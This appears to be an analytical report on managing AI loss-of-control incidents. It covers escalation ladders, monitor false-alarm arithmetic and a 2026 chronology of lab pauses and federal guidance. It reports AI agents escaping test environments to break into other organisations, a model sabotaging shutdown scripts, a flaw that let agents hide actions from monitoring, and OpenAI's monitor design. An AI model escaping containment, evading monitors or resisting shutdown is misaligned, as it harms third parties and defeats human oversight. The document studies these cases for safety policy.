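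The levels can also overlap. The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer was an isolated incident, which suggests level 2. But if the attack damaged the maintainer's reputation, it arguably caused measurable harm, which appears under level 4. Two officials could therefore both follow the scale and rate the same event differently.

The scale also has no rule for moving down a level. The think tank takes no position on the current level, but it says that all seven signs have appeared in research and in real use. The level should therefore be at least 2 under the think tank's own definitions. The level could never return to 1 unless the scale counted only recent incidents.

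### Automatic halts for accidents, escalation against an opponent

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes different responses for two kinds of loss of control. In an accident, systems interact too quickly or depend on one another too closely, much as trading programs can in a flash crash. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic halts that break the connections between systems and can reset quickly. An adversarial system works against the people trying to contain it, so a quick reset could let it carry on. Officials would instead authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

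| Class | Against an accident | Against a system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolation, compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI used as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated international action |
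| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, severed cross-border links | Shutdown of power supplies and industrial production |

The disruption stays within about one data centre at class 0, but at class 2 it could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. Under the cost-loss rule, if shutting off the power would do half as much harm as it prevented, officials should do it only when the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. Gruetzemacher says that automatic halts are generally unsuitable for class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, and that officials should have extremely strong confirmation before ordering one.

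As an exception, he suggests that some operators may need standing instructions to shut down without an order if strong confirmation would take too long and officials can't reach the people who control the infrastructure. Such a rule could prevent a miss, but a communications failure during an ordinary emergency might then be enough to cause a shutdown. The nuclear crews of 1979 and 1980 had several minutes and other sensors to check a false warning, while an operator who had lost contact might have neither.

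Responders also face the difficulty of knowing which kind of incident they are dealing with. Gruetzemacher describes accidents in which many AI systems coordinate unintentionally and so look like an opponent. His framework does not cover detection or verification, but he argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That is plausible at class 0, because a developer can isolate a system first and work out its intentions later. At class 2, however, the response is so harmful that poor detection would make the whole plan dangerous.

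He borrows the idea of a graduated ladder partly from Kahn, but uses it to match the response to the danger and to decide who must authorise each step, rather than to send signals to an opponent. If the system does adapt to what people do, each step may change what it does next, which is part of the problem Kahn dealt with.

### Whether other industries' ladders fit AI

Proposals for AI often cite nuclear shutdowns, collision warnings or trading halts. Those ladders depend on conditions that AI may not meet.

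| Condition | Reactor | Aircraft collision warning | Stock market | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed signal | Readings such as pressure and temperature | Estimated time to collision | Fall in an index | None for loss of control |
| Time to act | Seconds to stop the chain reaction, often hours to evacuate | 15–35 seconds for the final warning | Seconds to stop trading | Possibly seconds, possibly years |
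| Independent check | Several sensors and an outside regulator | The other aircraft's computer and, more slowly, controllers | Prices that everyone can see | Limited outside testing |
| Safe state | Shut down and cooled | Safely separated | Closed | Switched off, if no copy is running elsewhere |

The lack of a clear signal to trigger AI alerts is a serious problem. Detecting scheming or deception requires interpretation, while a collision warning needs only distance and speed. A monitor could watch for simpler events, such as an agent trying to reach a forbidden network, but even a good monitor would produce many false alarms. If a company's agents took 10 million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 10,000, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. With one real incident a week, that would be about 7,000 false alarms per incident. A second check would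 have to be inexpensive to run and independent of the first, and another AI model trained in a similar way might make the same mistakes.

Gomez and colleagues propose, as a partial answer, escalating certain events automatically without waiting to measure the harm. Theft of a model's weights is fairly easy to define, even if its consequences are unknown. Loss of developer control is harder to define because people have not yet agreed on what it means.

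Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI can act faster than people can respond, and that systems may already be in wide use by level 4. In response, Gruetzemacher proposes installing automatic halts in advance, as exchanges and reactor operators have done. These could solve the speed problem if someone can choose a reliable trigger. They would do little about what he calls "slow capture", in which people lose the skills and authority to do without AI over several years. Slow capture might never trigger a ladder designed for emergencies, so it needs regular reviews, like those that were supposed to keep the 1988 stock market triggers up to date.

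The lack of an independent observer is easier to fix. Somani and colleagues found that detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside validation. Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company has followed its procedures, but in an emergency somebody outside the company needs to see the data as it arrives. The reporting deadlines in the three state laws would not provide this access.

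Whether an AI system has a safe state depends on where it is running. A developer can usually stop a model on its own computers, as long as the model can't tamper with the switch. In experiments by Palisade Research, cited by the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's o3 model could alter the environment in which a shutdown script ran, and it sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 early trials so that it could finish its task. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage for some models but didn't eliminate it. Gruetzemacher wants systems to disconnect by default if their halt mechanism is damaged.

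Switching off an AI system is not enough if copies of it have spread elsewhere. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides parts of itself on people's devices and restarts when the emergency measures end. Nobody has shown that an AI system can do this, but if one could, a fixed time limit, like those used for stock market trading halts, would be a poor way to decide when to end the measures. He would restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" and lift the remaining limits only after verification. Verification may be difficult, because failing to find a hidden copy is weak evidence that none exists.

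The borrowed ladders therefore fit best inside a single company, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and the owner can reverse the stop, and fit badly at the scale of a country's networks or power supply. Gruetzemacher's main reply is that governments can start preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies now for the disruption a large shutdown would cause, without first agreeing on how to slow or control AI. Better preparation would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when the evidence was strong but incomplete.

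## AI incidents and pauses, June to December 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice between July and October 2026, after its AI agents reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. (An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using software tools.) In November Anthropic delayed its next model, although no particular incident prompted the delay. OpenAI wrote many of its rules for stopping and restarting while already dealing with the danger, as European regulators had done with volcanic ash in 2010.

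### Incidents that surfaced late

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

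OpenAI had a system for monitoring its agents but was not running it on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Without that monitoring, nobody inside OpenAI had a signal to act on. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack.

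Most of the other known incidents took longer to come to light. The table's figures for the Australian, Philadelphia and Google delays come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's 30 July disclosure.

| Incident | Developer | Delay | What the delay covers |
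|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | 9 days | From the start of the attack until OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | 84 days | From the access until OpenAI told Australia, in September |
| False tip to police in Philadelphia, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days | From the tip until its discovery, about 28 September |
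| Breaches of three organisations, from April | Anthropic | 91–120 days | From the earliest breach until Anthropic made them public |
| Breaches of three companies, May | Google | About 120 days | From the breaches until Google confirmed them |

Some of these delays are measured to when the developer found out, and others to when it told somebody. The difference matters legally because California's 15-day reporting limit starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so it would not have applied to the 72 days in which nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip to the police.

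Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. Companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. OpenAI told Australia after 84 days, which would have left an organisation with that policy less than a week to save its records. Google's notice came after four months, by which time the records would have been deleted.

The causes differed as well. Anthropic blamed most of its incidents on faulty test software and operational mistakes. In one set of tests, a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company because it was misinformed this way is still dangerous, but fixing the test setup would help more than retraining the model.

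Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 between July and October, though the article's own tally is over 80. About half reached somebody outside the company. By late October OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These counts are of little use for estimating the base rate, because developers have not matched them with the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble.

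### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had used a small ladder of this kind before the attack became public. Staff were trying out a model trained for very long tasks when they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access and wrote new tests based on the failures. OpenAI also improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

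The halts that followed the Hugging Face attack were larger. Many involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's September account, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

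| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | What it required to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Research use without those abilities | A security review of each piece of work |
| Two weeks, reported on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Security testing | Better-protected research environments and wider monitoring |
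| From 7 August | Work on Astra, an unreleased model, that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra work that met them | A move to secure environments |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Security tests in which agents tried to break out | Repairs, tighter network limits and no internet access during training |

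None of these pauses was complete. OpenAI halted the activity it considered most dangerous, let the rest continue, and prioritized safety research when moving work to the secure environments. This limited the disruption and let staff study the problem, but it depended on someone correctly judging which work was safe.

OpenAI's leaders made these decisions themselves. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. No regulator had to approve the restart, whereas the FAA decides when a grounded aircraft can fly again.

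### Astra reaches Critical

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

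The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stronger controls. It took this precaution without being certain it was needed, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a standard test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the material. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate trials, experts saw Astra find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

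In its framework, OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. By the time it assigned that rating, it had decided that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The confirmed rating therefore did not trigger a halt. OpenAI had already halted development because of its suspicion on 6 August that the model was Critical. Acting on that suspicion was cautious, but OpenAI also wrote the new requirements and judged that it had met them, all within four weeks.

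OpenAI based its case for release partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. In 56% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model that behaves well in one simulation may not do so in another, especially if it can tell it is being tested. The company also limited who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, starting with a small group of testers.

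### Thirty minutes to prove an alarm false

OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). If a detector flags something, automated investigators examine the agent's reasoning and actions for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The later investigators use more computing power, so most activity gets only the check that uses the least. The base-rate arithmetic supports putting the rungs in this order.

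OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. If those teams can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the work, so an engineer who says "we don't know yet" after half an hour has given a reason to stop. Under a more usual rule, staff would first have to show that the danger was real.

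The difference appears in the cases that remain unclear. In an invented example, 5 of 100 alerts are real. Within half an hour, staff can prove that 2 of the real ones are dangerous and that 80 of the 95 false ones are harmless, which leaves 18 undecided.

| Rule | Pauses | Needless pauses | Real dangers that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only if staff prove the danger | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Stop unless staff prove the alarm false | 20 | 15 | 0 |

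The second rule adds 15 needless pauses and stops 3 more real dangers. It is better if letting one danger continue does more than five times as much harm as a needless pause. That condition seems easy to meet when the activity is a training run that can resume the same afternoon and the danger is a break-in at another company.

Missile-warning officers used the opposite default in 1979 and 1983, when they held back because no second sensor had confirmed an attack. They were right to wait, because the next step could have led towards a nuclear launch. A pause in training is easy to reverse, so much weaker evidence can justify one.

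Under the rule, people still have to order the pause, so it isn't automatic. Up to an hour can pass between the first flag and the pause, long enough for an agent to do serious damage. The hour starts only when the monitoring system flags a concern, so the rule doesn't limit how long an agent can act unnoticed. In October, the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

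The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, though this varies a lot. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the estimate excludes OpenAI's computing for unmonitored activity.

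A similar step applies to customers. When the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. For developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

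### The second pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools. The company had restarted its largest training run 23 days earlier.

OpenAI's repair before the first restart was incomplete. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that after July OpenAI reduced its models' connections to the outside but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. During the second pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack these services, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

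OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This time it cut off all internet access during frontier training, and plans to keep it off until it has safeguards it considers adequate. Cutting off access is a better condition for restarting than completing a list of repairs, because it doesn't depend on engineers having found every flaw in the connections they leave open. It also makes the training environment less like the one where the model will later work.

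OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses reported by METR and Redwood that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving on this point, so a newer version can lose an improvement made in an older one. On 17 November the software developer Willison (2026) was already discussing how users rated a later version, Astra 6.2, so the halt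 had set OpenAI back by weeks rather than months.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others.

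Before resuming, Anthropic wants better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but nobody outside the company can tell what would satisfy it.

A third step is a 14-day pause after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model in research on improving later models. The pause is meant to give people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and criticism.

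Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. If each generation of models takes 90 days to produce, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 16%, and a 90-day wait could double it. The effect would be smaller if researchers made progress with older models during the wait.

Amodei presented these steps as voluntary and said no incident had caused the training delay. Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, though under its policy reaching the threshold does not by itself require a delay. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

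### The federal practices of 16 October

Three American agencies published guidance for such incidents on 16 October: the standards agency NIST, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term in official communications.

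According to National Law Review's summary, the guidance defines a control incident as agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and can concern task scope or human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident, although the risk of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys instructions that someone hid in a web page, that is an ordinary cyberattack, not a control incident. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would count as a control incident if nobody had asked for it, because the agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders.

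The guidance covers every stage of a ladder except a deadline for each step.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Starting work | Assess the risk, and begin or resume only when leaders are satisfied with it |
| Shutdown | Automatically stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke the passwords and keys they used |
| Investigation | Keep tamper-resistant logs; have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family |
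| Restart | Rebuild from verified versions, test the monitors and shutdown switches, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Notice | Tell everyone whose systems were affected, meet legal reporting duties, and voluntarily share details with NIST and the NSA |

The restart conditions are the most useful part. A developer can replay the agent's actions to see whether the new controls catch them, then record who decided to resume and what risk remains. OpenAI's first restart shows that a replay alone is not enough, because the September incident came through a different weakness. Using a different family of models for checking, as the agencies advise, also makes it less likely that an agent and its checker will make the same mistake.

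The practices are voluntary, although courts and insurers will probably treat them as a benchmark, according to National Law Review. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder objects mainly that the practices address developers and largely leave out the organisations that agents break into. He points out that the recommended monitoring omits records of which accounts and access keys an agent used, which are often the only evidence a victim has.

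Proposals to fill some of the gaps are under discussion. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST workshop report calls for contracts that require suppliers to notify their customers, and for common formats for incident reports. Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and AI risks but would not regulate. The board could do for AI some of what accident investigators do for aviation.

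### Safeguards by stage and limits for everyone

In August, OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, the company confines the model to closed environments. When employees start using it, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches it closely. When customers get access, the company adds protection against misuse and harmful behaviour on a large scale. It also has procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing them.

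The 2025 framework had focused on release and required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The Hugging Face attack showed that waiting until release was too late, because the agents did their damage before customers could use the model.

Four days later, Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry. Developers would agree on a level of ability that no AI would exceed until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded the proposal on 30 November. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and the limits could rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improve. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.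 The first threshold would concern whether people can monitor a model's behaviour.

They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

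A numerical limit would be better than thresholds that depend on words such as "significantly", but this limit on perplexity has serious faults. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account published on 1 December, reports that Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

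Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not set the first limit or a date for it. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it and what governments would do. For now, it has a signal and a general action, but no trigger value, decision-maker or time limit.

OpenAI wants shared limits because pausing alone in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic used nearly the same argument in February to justify dropping its general promise to pause. The argument better supports shared limits, because a rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage, while dropping the promise leaves the danger in place.

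### The channel to Beijing

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. At the end of November, in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei praised the White House for steps to "establish" this hotline. His wording confirms the plan but does not show that the hotline was working. Some delay would be normal, as it was with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres.

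Besides setting up a hotline, the two governments would have to agree on when to use it, including whether to report near misses and incidents that affected only their own companies. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published four days before the American announcement, called for common measurements and reporting procedures across countries. The October definitions give American agencies a starting point, but China did not help write them.

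### Too late, or too costly

Critics who think the companies acted too late can point out that OpenAI extended its monitoring only after agents had broken into another company, and cut off internet access only after a second escape. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". He also doubts a promise both companies made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He thinks the evaluators are useful but have received less access than that, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

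Pachocki agreed with part of this criticism. On 6 September he wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The same day OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day they worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Amodei tells those who want a complete stop that it would be neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and delay benefits in fields such as medicine. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognise that point. A written trigger for stopping would answer the objection, but Anthropic removed its clearest one in February.

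Others oppose any slowdown, or oppose one imposed by law. Trump has resisted broad restrictions on AI development. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He adds that only the largest companies could afford to comply, so the rules would protect them from competitors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that other critics have similar fears about competition.

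Amodei replies that voluntary action is not enough and that the rules must eventually bind all frontier developers. Universal rules address the disadvantage to a cautious company but not Le Pogam's worry about officials. If an agency can extend a waiting period, it matters who can review that decision and when the extension must end. Amodei's proposals for independent testing don't settle those questions.

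The time lost to a delay is easier to estimate. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Google has kept going and, by Freedom Bunker's count, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

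Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. This suggests investors were not alarmed, though one day's movement can have many causes.

Customers who defend computer systems are harmed more directly. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work to find and repair flaws. If attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, every week of restricted access leaves some of those flaws open. In response, OpenAI is widening access for defenders in stages, starting with the testers, and applying its strictest refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.
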